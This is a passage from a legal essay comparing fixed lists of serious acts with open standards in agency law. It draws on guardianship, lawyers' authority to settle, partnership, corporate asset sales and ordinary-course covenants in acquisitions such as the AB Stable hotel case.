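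Fixed categories can also rank harms badly. Annex 1 classes "any act" concerning the protected person's pet as administration, so under the decree's wording, giving away a lonely woman's dog is a routine act. Opening her a second savings account, however, was an act of disposition. The French justice ministry's civil affairs directorate, DACS, later announced that opening or changing an account at her usual bank would no longer require a judge's authorization, since judges could still check the guardian's accounts and bank records.

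Long lists are also prone to drafting mistakes. The decree as first published put procedural steps that do not forfeit the right to sue in both columns of Annex 1. The later text in DREETS Occitanie's *Liste des actes regardés comme actes d'administration ou comme actes de disposition* corrects the second entry to steps that do forfeit that right.

A category is much easier to apply than a forecast of harm. A guardian can tell that a transaction is a sale by reading the contract, but to predict whether it will hurt the protected person, he needs to know her other assets, her health, her future expenses and perhaps the housing market. Many guardians are relatives with no legal training. Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire de la DACS no CIV/01/09/C1 du 9 février 2009* (2009) expressed the hope that the decree's list would help people recognize a "serious act," which they previously had to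 work out from cases and commentary. A booklet for guardians from Ministère de la Justice (2025) attaches ready-made forms for asking a judge to approve the sale or letting of the person's home, or the surrender of a life insurance policy.

Outsiders also benefit, because they usually know less about the estate than the agent does. Revue Banque, a French banking journal, advises reading a vaguely worded mandate narrowly and limiting a general one to acts of administration. When an agent asks to mortgage a customer's house, a bank employee can follow this advice more easily than advice to refuse transactions that would be unusually harmful to that customer.

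This reply is persuasive for land, where sales are infrequent, the sums are large and a short delay to obtain permission is usually tolerable. It is weaker for a portfolio, where one trade may be trivial but fifty similar trades may change everything the person owns. Annex 2 allows for that difference, but this makes it harder for third parties to check whether the guardian needs authorization. A notary handling a sale of land can see at once that the guardian needs it, while a broker who receives an order to sell shares can't tell whether the guardian has judged the sale's consequences correctly without seeing the rest of the estate.

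## A lawyer's lack of implied authority to settle a client's claim

Under the American uniform act, a friend with an "all acts" power of attorney can settle the absent owner's lawsuit. In most American states, the lawyer the owner hires for that lawsuit can't settle it without specific permission from her or the friend, even though the lawyer knows far more about the case. But the friend's job is to make the owner's decisions while she is away, whereas a lawyer can almost always ask his client.

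### Decisions that belong to the client

A lawsuit involves many small choices, and a client who had to approve each one would get little benefit from hiring a lawyer. In *Blanton v. Womancare, Inc.*, Grodin (1985) wrote for the Supreme Court of California that a trial needs "one captain per ship." For example, the lawyer decides whether to call a witness, and the court and the other side can rely on that decision even if the client openly objects in court.

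Rule 1.2(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own ethics rules, lets the client decide whether to settle. The District of Columbia's version, quoted in *Makins v. District of Columbia* (Nebeker, 2004), requires a lawyer to "abide by a client's decision whether to accept an offer of settlement."

The American Law Institute takes the same view in its *Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers* (2000). Section 22 imposes an express-grant requirement, because the client decides whether to settle and on what terms unless she has validly authorized the lawyer to make that "particular decision." Under the comments, a lawyer may normally start and conduct settlement talks but may not conclude them, because a settlement "definitively disposes of client rights." If a lawyer settles without authority and the client refuses the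 deal, the comments to section 27 provide that the opponent bears the inconvenience, since the opponent should know that clients normally have to approve settlements.

Criminal defendants keep similar decisions for themselves, including whether to plead guilty, give up a jury, testify or forgo an appeal, according to Justia's *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018). McCoy's lawyer thought conceding guilt offered the best chance of avoiding a death sentence. UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* recounts that he told the jury his client had committed three murders, although McCoy firmly objected and testified that he had an alibi. The jury returned three death verdicts. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, with three justices dissenting, because the lawyer had violated McCoy's rights under the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees the assistance of counsel.

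The *McCoy* majority's reason, which Constitutional Law Reporter (2018) quotes, was that a client may want something different from what his lawyer is pursuing, not that the lawyer had misjudged the odds. A defendant may be unable to bear admitting that he killed members of his own family, or he may prefer a slim chance of acquittal to life in prison. Similarly, a lawyer may settle a civil claim for a good price when the client cares more about something other than money. But *McCoy* protects a defendant who expressly insists on his innocence, whereas the settlement rule also protects a client who has said nothing.

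### Two clients who rejected their lawyers' deals

Harriette Blanton sued a California clinic, a medical student and a supervising doctor, alleging that the student had perforated her uterus during an abortion. In July 1981, two days before trial, her lawyer, Wesley Harris, agreed to send the case to binding arbitration, although Blanton had told him she would accept arbitration only if she could still have a trial afterward. Harris later testified that he hadn't known arbitration could be binding. The agreement capped any award at $15,000 and let a defense lawyer choose the arbitrator from among lawyers who mostly defended malpractice cases. Harris also dropped the supervising doctor from the suit.

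Blanton found out nearly three months later, fired Harris and asked the court to cancel the agreement. The trial judge refused, apparently because the judge saw the agreement as a procedural matter for the lawyer to decide, and the arbitrator then ruled against her. If the agreement stood, she would lose her trial, any chance of recovering more than $15,000 and, after the arbitrator's ruling, the whole claim.

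The Supreme Court of California set aside the agreement and the award. Earlier cases had established that merely hiring a lawyer doesn't authorize him to settle, and Grodin applied the same reasoning to arbitration. A lawyer can't impair the client's "substantial rights" on his own authority, so he also can't abandon an essential defense, agree to purely nominal damages or give up an appeal. Chief Justice Bird agreed with the result but objected that the majority gave lawyers no guidelines. She would at least have said that giving up a jury is always the client's decision. Her objection seems fair, because "substantial rights" is an open standard with a few settled examples. Settlement is the clearest example. As early as 1901, the U.S. Supreme Court thought nobody could successfully dispute that a lawyer can't settle a claim merely because the client hired him.

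Brenda Makins, a former employee of the District of Columbia's Department of Corrections, sued the District for sex discrimination and retaliatory firing, and she wanted her job back. Her lawyer, John Harrison, attended a settlement conference in 2000 without her. After two and a half hours of negotiating, he left the room with his cell phone, apparently to call her, then came back and shook hands on a deal. Makins would receive $99,000, and her record would show that she had resigned. The deal did not give her the job back, and she refused to sign it.

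Makins and Harrison disagreed about whether she had allowed him to settle without reinstatement. The federal trial judge didn't resolve the dispute but enforced the deal, ruling that Harrison had apparent authority because the District's lawyers could reasonably believe that he spoke for his client.

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals disagreed. Nebeker, writing for the court, accepted that Makins had let Harrison attend and negotiate, but found that she had done nothing to suggest he could agree to a settlement. The District's lawyers knew about the phone calls only from Harrison, and an agent can't create apparent authority through his own claims to have it. They were also bound by the same ethics rules as Harrison, so they knew that the decision to settle was Makins's.

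Judge Ruiz concurred in the result only on a narrow view of the facts. She noted that ethics rules forbid lawyers to contact the other side's client directly, so they have to take each other's word. Harrison had represented Makins for years, and he had left the room to phone her between offers. It was normal for the District's lawyers to believe him. But they could have asked Harrison to put Makins on the line while everyone listened, or made the deal conditional on her signature. Either precaution would have been easy to take without bypassing her lawyer.

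The ruling left open whether the settlement bound Makins. The D.C. Circuit (2004) set aside the order that had enforced it on the basis of apparent authority, but sent the case back because Harrison might have had actual authority.

### Why Georgia and England bind the client

Georgia has the opposite rule, which its Supreme Court set out in *Brumbelow v. N. Propane Gas Co.* (1983), reproduced by Go Syfert. A plaintiff's lawyer told the other side that the plaintiff accepted its offer, but the plaintiff then denied ever agreeing. The court held that an opponent may treat a lawyer's authority to settle as complete unless the opponent knows that the client has limited that authority. A client who limited it privately must seek a remedy from the lawyer.

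Georgia's bar rules forbade lawyers to settle without the client's permission, and a state statute requires "special authority" before a lawyer accepts less than the full amount of a claim in cash. The court did not apply the statute because it generally concerns the relationship between lawyer and client, and claims for a fixed sum. Georgia and the District of Columbia both prohibit lawyers from settling without permission, but they disagree about whether the client is bound when a lawyer does so anyway.

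The leading English case is *Waugh v. H.B. Clifford & Sons* (1982). Homeowners sued a builder over defective houses, and the two sides' solicitors negotiated a deal under which the builder would buy the houses at a price set by a valuer. The builder told an employee of its solicitors that it would not accept a particular valuer. The message never reached the negotiating solicitor, who agreed to that valuer. The Court of Appeal held the builder to the deal.

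*Compromise of Action by Counsel* (1989) quotes an example from Lord Justice Brightman's judgment in which a defendant's solicitor offers £100,000 to settle a defamation case. The solicitor may be grossly negligent if he doesn't ask his client first, since he knows what the client can afford. But the plaintiff doesn't know that and can't be expected to guess how large an offer must be before it needs checking. Under this rule, the size of the settlement doesn't affect the opponent's right to rely on it, but the solicitor can't bind his client on matters collateral to the lawsuit.

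Older English cases protected barristers more than attorneys. In *Swinfen v. Lord Chelmsford* (1860), the court held that a client could not sue a barrister who had settled her case against her instructions if he had acted in good faith. In *Fray v. Voules* (1859), an attorney who ignored an instruction not to settle was liable to his client even though the settlement was reasonable and benefited the client.

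There are good arguments for binding the client. She chose the lawyer and knows what she told him, while her opponent can't see her private instructions. People also regret settlements and may misremember what they agreed to. *Fisher Jones Greenwood v Allen* (Brown, 2013) concerned an English client, Pamela Allen, whose solicitors had agreed by telephone that she would pay £47,500 to end a dispute. She later claimed she had been under pressure or hadn't given authority. The judge found that she had authorized the deal and dismissed her account as "creative reconstruction."

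The American majority rule would also have bound Allen, because she had consented. But an opponent who has to litigate what a client privately told her lawyer loses much of the benefit of settling. About four years after the handshake in Makins's case, no court had yet decided what she had told Harrison.

Georgia's rule avoids that dispute. *Hayes v. National Service Industries* (Hoeveler, 1999) applied it to a claim much like Makins's. Robin Hayes, a sales representative, sued her former employer for discrimination. Her lawyer told the company's lawyer that he had her authority to settle for $15,000, but she said he didn't. The federal appeals court enforced the settlement without needing to decide who was right.

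### One settlement under both rules

Suppose that before the $99,000 settlement, Makins had told Harrison never to settle without reinstatement, and that her claim was worth $150,000 after allowing for the risk of losing at trial.

Under the District of Columbia's rule, she still has a claim worth $150,000. Her former employer loses both a deal that would have saved it $51,000 and the money it spent negotiating.

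Under Georgia's rule, the employer can enforce the settlement. Makins receives $99,000 and has to seek the other $51,000 from Harrison. She must prove what she told him and show that she would have done better without the settlement, which may mean arguing much of the original case again. She bears the loss if he can't pay, and damages from him would not restore her job.

The results change if Makins's claim was worth only $60,000. Under Georgia's rule, she is $39,000 better off and has no financial loss to sue over. Under the District of Columbia's rule, she can get the same benefit by ratifying the deal or can reject it, and the employer bears the cost of her having that choice without paying for it.

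Even so, the majority rule usually puts the loss on the side that could have avoided it more easily. The opponent can ask for the client's signature before it treats the case as over. The client may not know her lawyer is about to make a deal, and Blanton didn't find out for months. The English rule makes more sense when the lawyers settle in the middle of a trial, or when the client is a company and nobody with the power to sign is nearby.

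### Missed deadlines

A lawyer can also ruin a claim by failing to file it on time. The court may dismiss it, and the client generally can't revive it just by showing that she never authorized the delay.

Before her settlement, Allen had already lost much of her claim, for which she blamed two firms of solicitors. She was suing her former solicitors over a lost chance to buy a barn, which she had hoped to develop and sell at a profit. The court made several "unless orders" about disclosure and her lost profits. An unless order penalizes a party who doesn't do something by a set date, often by striking out all or part of the claim. The court eventually struck out so much of Allen's claim that her own barrister called the rest "uneconomical to fight."

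Courts can reasonably treat a missed deadline differently from a settlement. A settlement is a contract, so both sides must agree to it, and the opponent can check whether the client has agreed. A deadline applies whether or not the client agrees to it. If lack of permission were an excuse, courts would have to forgive almost every missed deadline, because clients hardly ever authorize their lawyers to miss one. Express-grant rules don't prevent omissions outside the courtroom either. A rule that keeps the absent owner's friend from selling her house can't stop him from forgetting to renew its insurance.

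To the client, however, the difference can seem arbitrary, because a missed deadline can destroy "substantial rights" as thoroughly as a settlement. In *Sanker v. Brown* (1985), published on Justia, a California lawyer signed an arbitration agreement without noticing that it was binding, a mistake he called "purely inadvertent." The court followed *Blanton* and reversed the judgment against his client. If he had instead written the wrong filing date in his calendar, an equally innocent mistake, his client might have lost the case for good. The difference is even harder to justify because an opponent who settles has at least promised something in return, while one who benefits from a missed deadline may have given up nothing.

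The distinction is easier to defend if judges can forgive some lapses. In California, a party can lose the right to a civil jury by failing to appear, to ask for a jury in time or to deposit the fees, but Bird noted that the judge may allow a jury anyway. Grodin also mentioned a commentator's view that cases on lawyers' authority depend largely on harm to the other side, the court's time and how promptly the client objects. A judge who took that approach to deadlines could excuse a document that arrived two days late if the delay hurt nobody, but refuse to reopen a case after years of silence. Much like Robin Hayes, a client who can't get such relief can pursue only her own lawyer.

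## Open standards for extraordinary acts in agency and partnership law

Any list of dangerous acts leaves some out. For example, a rule against unauthorized settlements does not protect a client whose lawyer misses a deadline. Some courts and drafters have therefore preferred an open standard, under which a judge or jury decides afterward whether the particular principal, in that line of business, would have expected the agent to do what he did.

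The best argument for a standard is that nobody can foresee every way of doing harm. Suppose the absent owner's letter lets her friend do anything except sell or mortgage her house. He could still lease it for 99 years at a low fixed rent, and she could never live there again. If the letter had also excluded long leases, he could still have given someone an option to buy the house next spring for half its value. A list can also cover harmless acts, such as the nephew's $50 birthday present.

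Selling an apartment is also routine for a landlord who owns two hundred but a serious step for a widow who owns only one. A single list of acts that require express authority will either hinder the landlord's agent in routine sales or let the widow's agent sell her only apartment without that authority. A judge decides each case separately and can treat the two owners differently.

### Incidental authority

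Courts had a version of this standard long before the modern Restatement. In *Justice Gorsuch's Take on the Major Questions Doctrine*, an essay on constitutional law, Natelson (2026) explains that eighteenth-century courts read a list of granted powers strictly but usually let the agent use "incidental" powers as well. An incidental power had to be less important than the granted power, and either a customary way of using that power or reasonably necessary for using it.

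Natelson's example is a steward appointed to manage a landowner's estate. The steward could lease individual plots to tenants for short terms, because such leases were less important than managing the whole estate and stewards customarily granted them. He couldn't sell the land, because a sale was as important as management and was neither a customary nor a necessary part of it. The parties could also exclude all incidental powers by saying so in the document.

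The leading case on the second half of the test is *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), from the English Court of Exchequer. A mine's manager had fallen behind on wages, and the workers had obtained warrants to seize materials belonging to the mine. He borrowed from a bank to pay them. When the bank sued, the court held that the manager had no authority to borrow on the owners' credit. In the passage that Natelson quotes, the court said that he was appointed to run the mine "in the usual manner," and that nobody had proved that he had express authority to borrow or that the business ordinarily required it. Borrowing enough to pay some wages is surely less important than running a mine, so he seems to have lacked authority because the loan was neither customary nor necessary, rather than because of its importance.

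The emergency made no difference, as Justice Gorsuch noted when he cited the case in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a dispute over presidential tariffs. The result was rather harsh on the bank, whose money may have saved the owners' equipment. The court looked at how people normally run mines. The bank would have had a decent case if the court had instead considered what these owners would have wanted that week.

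Later courts treated the result as a fixed rule about borrowing. In *Alderson, Guardian, Etc., v. Crocker and Others*, tried in a federal court in Ohio in 1886, a California banker sued the Cleveland owners of a gold mine for $12,979.14, most of it from orders and checks that their superintendent had written. Judge Welker told the jury that the superintendent could not borrow without express authority, but could hire workers, buy materials on credit and give people written orders for what the mine owed them. Under his instructions, the owners had to repay the banker for any of those orders he had cashed in good faith. They owed nothing for checks the superintendent wrote to himself with no money on deposit, because that was borrowing. The jury found for the banker.

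This distinction is a fine one, because in both cases the banker has paid out money and the owners seem to owe him for it. But when he cashes a worker's order, he pays a debt the owners already had, so their total debt stays the same. When he hands cash to the superintendent, the owners have a new debt and only the superintendent's word for where the money went.

English courts were equally firm about written powers of attorney. ICLR's headnote to the 1893 case *Bryant, Powis, and Bryant Ltd v La Banque Du Peuple* reads "Power to Borrow must be express." By then a lender could treat borrowing almost as if it were on a list of powers that must be granted expressly, although no legislature had written one. This makes the standard easier to use but brings back some of the rigidity that standards are supposed to avoid.

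### Serious consequences outside the transaction

The modern Restatement relies less on custom and more on what the particular principal would expect. The comments to section 2.02 warn agents about acts with significant legal consequences separate from the transaction the principal requested. Their examples are giving a creditor a security interest in the principal's property and confessing judgment, which means signing a document that lets a creditor obtain a court judgment without a trial. Before doing either, a reasonable agent considers whether someone in the principal's position, with the same aims, would expect it.

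Suppose a bakery's owner tells an employee to buy a delivery van on credit. The seller will normally want the right to repossess the van if the bakery doesn't pay, and the owner should expect that. If the seller also wants a mortgage on the bakery, the employee should check with the owner first, because losing the building is a different kind of risk from losing the van. The arbitration clause hidden in the contract for first-edition books fails for much the same reason.

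So an act's seriousness alone doesn't put it outside the agent's authority. An agent hired to sell a house may sell it, even though a sale is a very serious act, because the principal asked for it. The comments are about serious acts that the agent adds to the assigned job.

### What a company president may do

A company president usually has much wider authority than a mine manager. According to the Second Circuit in *Lee v. Jenkins Brothers* (1959), the most widely cited rule was that a president could bind the company in the usual and regular course of business but not by "extraordinary" contracts. The court admitted that applying the rule depended on what "extraordinary" meant and that past cases gave no consistent answer.

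Jenkins Brothers had agreed to buy a factory in Connecticut, which it took over in 1920, and was anxious to keep the people who ran it, including Bernard Lee, the 30-year-old business manager. Lee claimed that Farnham Yardley, the president of Jenkins, met him in a hotel suite and promised him a pension of up to $1,500 a year from the age of 60, whatever happened in the meantime. Nobody wrote this down. The company fired Lee in 1945, when he was 55, and he sued for the pension ten years later. By the trial in 1957, he was the only person from the meeting still alive.

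Lee lost because two of the three judges found that his own testimony didn't show a promise of anything beyond the pension credit that the other transferred employees received. Judge Medina, writing for the majority, also considered what would follow if Yardley had made the promise. There was no evidence that the company had given Yardley actual authority, so the issue was apparent authority, which depended on what Lee could reasonably believe.

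The company compared the pension to a contract of employment for life, which courts generally treated as extraordinary. Medina found that many courts had called these contracts extraordinary without giving a reason, citing only other courts that had done the same. Courts that gave reasons said that lifetime contracts restricted future directors, exposed the company to very large liabilities and ran for a long, indefinite time. Only the last reason applied to Lee's pension.

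Medina also pointed out that Yardley could have offered Lee a starting salary of $10,000 instead of $4,000 without anyone doubting his authority. Over Lee's 25 years at the company, the extra $6,000 a year would have come to $150,000, while a pension of $1,500 a year from age 60 to 80 would have cost $30,000. So a rule that let presidents set salaries but not promise pensions would have blocked the cheaper promise.

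The majority concluded that a jury could have found apparent authority. The relevant facts included the officer's position, the company's size and usual practices, the circumstances and reasonableness of the contract, and the amounts involved. The decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because a federal court was predicting what Connecticut courts would do, on facts it had only assumed.

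Judge Learned Hand disagreed on both points. He would have let a jury decide whether to believe Lee, but he thought a president had no authority to make a contract for the length of someone's life. He listed six states where this was settled law. He acknowledged that courts made an exception when a company promised a lifetime job to settle an injured worker's claim, and admitted that this was "a little hard to justify rationally." Medina has the better argument about pensions. But under Hand's rule, Lee's lawyer could have told him in 1920 to get the board's approval.

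Whether the same kind of act binds a company can depend on the officer and the business. The mine manager couldn't borrow, but the *Michigan Law Review* describes a case in which a company had to honor a $25,000 note that its general manager had signed without permission, even though he kept the money. He was also the company's executive vice-president, treasurer and a director, and the lender had reasonably relied on appearances.

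Unusual promises can also bind a company if they serve its business. The California Supreme Court recounts *Freeman v. River Farms Co.*, in which a farming company's president promised that it would cash a levee district's warrants. Contractors relied on this promise when they did repairs on neighboring land. The company didn't usually do this, but the arrangement helped protect the farm from floods, and the promise bound the company. In *Liebermann v. Princeway Realty Corp*, by contrast, a president made a gratuitous promise to someone who didn't work for the company. The court found the promise neither customary nor necessary, so it did not bind the company without the board's approval.

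### The list that partnership law dropped

Partnership law is a useful test of listing extraordinary acts because its drafters wrote such a list in 1914 and dropped it in the 1990s. Weidner notes in *The Revised Uniform Partnership Act Midstream* that every state except Louisiana enacted the 1914 Uniform Partnership Act and that the drafters left it unchanged for more than 75 years.

Each partner is an agent of the firm for its ordinary business, so a partner in a restaurant can order fish without a meeting. But Section 9(3) of the 1914 act named five acts that needed the authority of all the other partners, unless they had abandoned the business:

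- assigning the firm's property in trust for its creditors, or to someone who promised to pay its debts
- disposing of the firm's goodwill, which is roughly the value of its name and customers
- doing anything else that would make it impossible to carry on the ordinary business
- confessing a judgment against the firm
- submitting a claim or liability of the firm to arbitration.

The third item is an open standard. The drafters evidently knew they couldn't name every act that would end a business, so they named two and described the rest by their effect. Whether a partner needed consent to sell a restaurant's only oven would have depended on how soon the restaurant could replace it.

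The revised act has no such list. In the official comments, which the Maine Legislature printed with its version of the act, the drafters left the courts to decide the outer limits of a partner's power. They thought most of the five acts, such as disposing of goodwill, would probably still be beyond a partner's apparent authority. But they thought dropping the list would allow more flexibility in some situations, particularly arbitration, where they considered it "archaic" to always require every partner's consent to submit a claim.

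Arbitration supports the objection to a fixed list. In 1914, American courts often refused to enforce agreements to arbitrate future disputes, and a partner who sent a claim to arbitration was doing something unusual. In 1925, Congress passed a statute supporting arbitration, and arbitration clauses later became common in business contracts. The danger had changed, but nobody amended the list. A court applying an ordinary-course standard could have taken the change into account.

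Arbitration can still be a serious matter. If the court had upheld the agreement Harriette Blanton's lawyer made, she could have recovered at most $15,000. Louisiana and Switzerland still require agents to have specific authority to agree to arbitration. The entry was out of date for a partnership that buys supplies on standard terms, but perhaps not for one that sends its only valuable claim to an arbitrator the other side picked. A standard lets a court treat those two cases differently.

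The revised act dropped the list, but an act outside the ordinary course still needs the consent of all the partners, so one partner cannot sell the firm over the others' objections. A majority can settle disagreements about ordinary matters. Dropping the list changed how people find out which acts are outside the ordinary course. A bank offered a confession of judgment signed by one partner could once check the statute to see whether that signature was enough. Now it has to rely on the drafters' "probably" or ask the other partners to sign.

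The organization that dropped this list later wrote the eight-act list for powers of attorney in 2006. The two decisions concern very different principals. Partners are usually competent adults who work in the same business, can read its accounts and will share its losses. If one does something strange, the others have the motive and the ability to object. A principal with advanced dementia has no such protection, so she benefits more from a definite rule, even if it sometimes blocks a sensible act.

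### Selling substantially all of a company's assets

In corporate law, an officer's title is a weak basis for authority to make the most serious sales, as LexPlug's *Jennings v. Pittsburgh Mercantile Co* explains. In that 1964 case, a vice-president asked a broker to find offers for the sale and leaseback of all the company's real property. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that neither his title nor his earlier requests for offers gave him apparent authority to bind the company to such an unusual deal.

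In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 271 of the corporation statute requires a shareholder vote as well as board approval before a company sells "all or substantially all" of its assets. The statute doesn't define "substantially all," so the courts had to decide what it means.

In *Gimbel v. Signal Companies* (1974), the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Signal, a conglomerate, could sell its oil business for $480 million without a shareholder vote. The court considered whether the assets were vital to the company's operations, and whether the sale was out of the ordinary and would substantially affect the company's existence and purpose. The oil business made up about 26 percent of Signal's total assets and 41 percent of its net worth, but only about 15 percent of its revenue and earnings. Signal had started as an oil company, but by then it routinely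 bought and sold businesses.

In *Katz v. Bregman* (1981), the same court required a vote on the sale of a subsidiary that held 51 percent of the parent's assets and earned about 45 percent of its sales revenue. The parent made steel drums and planned to switch to plastic ones. In *Hollinger v. Hollinger International* (2004), the court allowed a newspaper company to sell the group that published London's *Daily Telegraph* without a vote, although the group made up more than half of the company's value. The judge read "substantially all" as "essentially everything," and the company would still own a profitable newspaper business in Chicago after the sale.

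A lawyer who had read only *Katz* would probably have advised Hollinger to hold a vote. The results can be reconciled because the company in *Katz* was leaving its historic business while Hollinger was keeping a large part of its own, but the percentages alone would not have predicted them. The Model Business Corporation Act, which many other states follow, had already added numbers to its standard in 1999. It requires shareholders to approve a sale that would leave the company without a "significant continuing business activity." A company certainly meets that test if it keeps a business with at least 25 percent of its total assets and at least 25 percent of either its revenue or its pre-tax income from continuing operations.

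### Asking before acting

The usual objection to open standards is that the agent learns the limit of his authority only when a court rules. If Yardley did promise Lee a pension in 1920, no court discussed his authority to do so until 39 years later, after he had died. The other party has the same difficulty. The bank in *Hawtayne* had already lent the manager the money when it found out that he had no authority to borrow.

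This problem affects company sales less, because shareholders often hear about a sale in time to sue before it closes. In *Gimbel*, the court ruled within a month of the board's approval of the sale. A mine's owners get no such notice before its manager borrows from a bank.

Defenders of standards can reply that the agent can ask instead of guessing. The bakery employee can settle the mortgage question with one phone call to the owner, whose answer will be better than any list because she knows what she wants. The outsider can ask too. Judge Welker told the jury that once the mine's account was heavily overdrawn, the banker had a duty to make reasonable inquiries of the owners in Cleveland.

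Under maritime law, the master of a ship could borrow on the owner's credit in an emergency if he couldn't communicate with the owner in time, so a master in a remote port had more power than one who could easily reach the owner. In *The Julia Blake*, a case about a master who had pledged his ship's cargo for a loan, the U.S. Supreme Court said that whether a master faced a real necessity depended on the circumstances of each case. Lenders had to make inquiries and judge at their own risk whether the cargo's owner would have made the same pledge.

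This reply works well for an honest agent who knows he is in doubt, but it doesn't help much when he sees no problem. Blanton's lawyer, who thought arbitration was never binding, had no reason to ask. A list might have alerted him, since he would have needed only to recognize the word "arbitration." A dishonest agent won't ask either, because he expects the principal to refuse.

The agent also can't ask for permission when the principal is unable to answer. If the absent owner is hiking in Peru, her friend can wait a week and ask her before he sells her house. If she is in a coma and the hospital wants payment, he has to decide alone whether she would have wanted the sale, and the buyer has to decide whether to trust him. A letter expressly authorizing the sale would have helped them both.

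## Ordinary-course covenants and consent lists in acquisitions

When one company agrees to buy another, the seller usually promises to meet an open standard, which is to keep running the business in its ordinary course until the buyer takes over. Theseller usually also promises not to take certain serious actions, listed in the contract, without the buyer's consent.

Ordinary-course covenants cover the period between signing and closing. The two sides commit to a price and terms at signing, and the buyer pays and receives the company at closing. Months can pass in between while the buyer raises money and regulators review the deal. During that time the seller still owns and runs the business, but the buyer has already agreed to the price.

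This gives the seller bad incentives. Suppose a family has agreed to sell its furniture company for $100 million and may keep any spare cash in the company's accounts at closing. If the family cancels $500,000 of advertising in the month before closing, it keeps the $500,000, and the buyer gets a company with fewer orders. The family could also end an embarrassing lawsuit by having the company promise payments that start after the buyer takes over.

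The family acts for itself, not as the buyer's agent. It takes no instructions from the buyer and owes the buyer no duty of loyalty. If the company borrows from a bank without the consent the contract requires, the loan is normally still valid, and the buyer's remedy is to refuse to close or to claim damages from the family. These contracts are therefore useful examples of how lawyers draft limits on someone else's conduct, but they don't show when an agent's act binds a principal.

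### What each part of the contract catches

Lawyers call the general promise an ordinary-course covenant and the named restrictions negative covenants. For the furniture company, the list might require the buyer's consent before the company:

- borrows more than $1 million
- spends more than $250,000 on any one machine
- issues any shares
- settles a lawsuit for more than $100,000.

The contract may add that the buyer can't unreasonably withhold its consent.

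With this list, the company's finance director can see that a $1.2 million loan needs consent without guessing whether a judge would call it ordinary.

Suppose the family stops supplying furniture shops and sells only through its own website. Nothing on the list covers that change, but the general promise protects the buyer, who agreed to buy a company whose chairs were in 300 shops. The general promise can also cover a series of smaller acts. Twenty new machines at $240,000 each would cost $4.8 million, and none would need consent under the list.

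The list requires the buyer's consent for some acts that the general promise would allow. Suppose the company promised a carpenter years ago that he would get ten shares, worth $200 in total, when he retired, and he retires a month before closing. Giving him the shares hardly changes how the company operates, but the list covers "any shares," so the family has to ask the buyer first. This is a nuisance, but the buyer is paying for the whole company and doesn't want to discover later that someone else owns a small part of it.

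Although the list requires consent only for loans above $1 million, a $900,000 loan could still break the general promise if the company has never borrowed before. A careful drafter says which provision controls, so the family doesn't assume it can borrow any amount below the threshold.

### Fifteen hotels in a pandemic

In September 2019, a company controlled by Mirae, a Korean financial group, agreed to pay $5.8 billion for Strategic Hotels & Resorts, which owned fifteen luxury hotels. The seller belonged to Anbang, a Chinese insurer. The parties set the closing for April 17, 2020.

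By then, Strategic had closed two of the hotels completely and was running the other thirteen as what it called "closed but open." Those thirteen served no food except room service and had shut or limited their gyms, pools and spas. Strategic had laid off or furloughed more than 5,200 full-time-equivalent employees. The buyer refused to complete the purchase, and the seller sued to force it to do so.

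Laster (2020), in *AB Stable VIII LLC v MAPS Hotels and Resorts One LLC*, ruled for the buyer in the Delaware Court of Chancery. He accepted that Strategic's changes were reasonable and warranted by the pandemic. The seller argued that Strategic had stayed within the ordinary course because it had done what hotel companies ordinarily do in a pandemic. Its expert compared Strategic with competitors, and its lawyers argued that Mirae's own hotels had taken similar steps.

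The argument failed because the seller had promised that the business would operate "only in the ordinary course of business consistent with past practice" in all material respects. Laster explained that a judge can normally compare a company's conduct with both its own past conduct and that of comparable companies. The words "only" and "consistent with past practice" ruled out the second comparison, so what other hotels did in the spring of 2020 didn't matter.

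Strategic's history didn't help the seller much. Its top executive said the company had responded the same way to the 2008 financial crisis, but admitted that it had not closed spas or gyms then. Its hotels were 72 percent full on average in 2008, while the forecast for 2020 was 28 percent.

The seller's promise about the business as a whole was also unqualified, unlike its promise to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep the hotels stocked with supplies such as food and linen. A good reason for breaking an unqualified promise is generally no defense. It also did not matter whether Strategic or the brands that managed the hotels had made the changes, because the promise covered how the business operated, whoever was responsible.

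Earlier Delaware decisions were similar. In *Cooper Tire* (2014), after Cooper, an American tire maker, agreed to sell itself, a hostile partner in its Chinese joint venture got workers to seize the factory. Cooper stopped paying suppliers that kept shipping materials there. The court thought this may have been reasonable, but held that Cooper had still departed from the ordinary course.

The seller relied instead on *FleetBoston* (2003), where a credit card business offered its existing customers very low interest rates before the deal closed. The court found no breach, partly because the business had to match its competitors, but also because the rates and the volume of these accounts were consistent with past practice. Laster read the case as allowing a seller to adapt within the business's normal range of operations, which closing hotels and restaurants plainly exceeded.

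His best argument came from the consent clause. If every sensible response to an emergency counted as ordinary, the seller would rarely need to ask the buyer for anything. The clause makes more sense if unusual acts need the buyer's consent even when they are wise, and here the buyer could not unreasonably withhold it. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in December 2021 on the ordinary-course ground, emphasizing that the seller had made drastic changes without first getting the buyer's consent.

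The result is still hard on the seller. A separate provision let the buyer refuse to close if the business suffered a "material adverse effect," roughly a severe loss of value. That provision excluded losses from "natural disasters and calamities," and Laster held that the pandemic was a calamity. So the buyer carried the risk that a pandemic would make the hotels less valuable, but it could refuse to close because of how the hotels responded to it.

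Laster replied that the two provisions deal with different risks, one to the value of the business and the other to how it operates, and that the parties could have written the same exceptions into both. That is a fair reading of the contract, but an event that empties hotels will almost always change how they operate, so the exception for calamities protected the seller much less than it must have seemed to at signing.

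The seller also suggested that the law required it to change the hotels' operations, but it barely developed this argument, and Laster treated the argument as waived. His decision is therefore weak authority on cases where a government order leaves the seller no choice.

Quinn Emanuel, the buyer's law firm, reports in *QE Wins Rare Victory For Buyer in Delaware Terminated Takeover Case* that the buyer recovered its $581.7 million deposit with interest, $3.685 million in damages, and its legal fees. The trial court had a second reason for excusing the buyer from closing. Someone had recorded forged deeds to some of the hotels, and the title insurers would not provide the coverage the contract required. The buyer would therefore have won at trial even if Strategic had kept every restaurant open.

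### A company that made smaller changes

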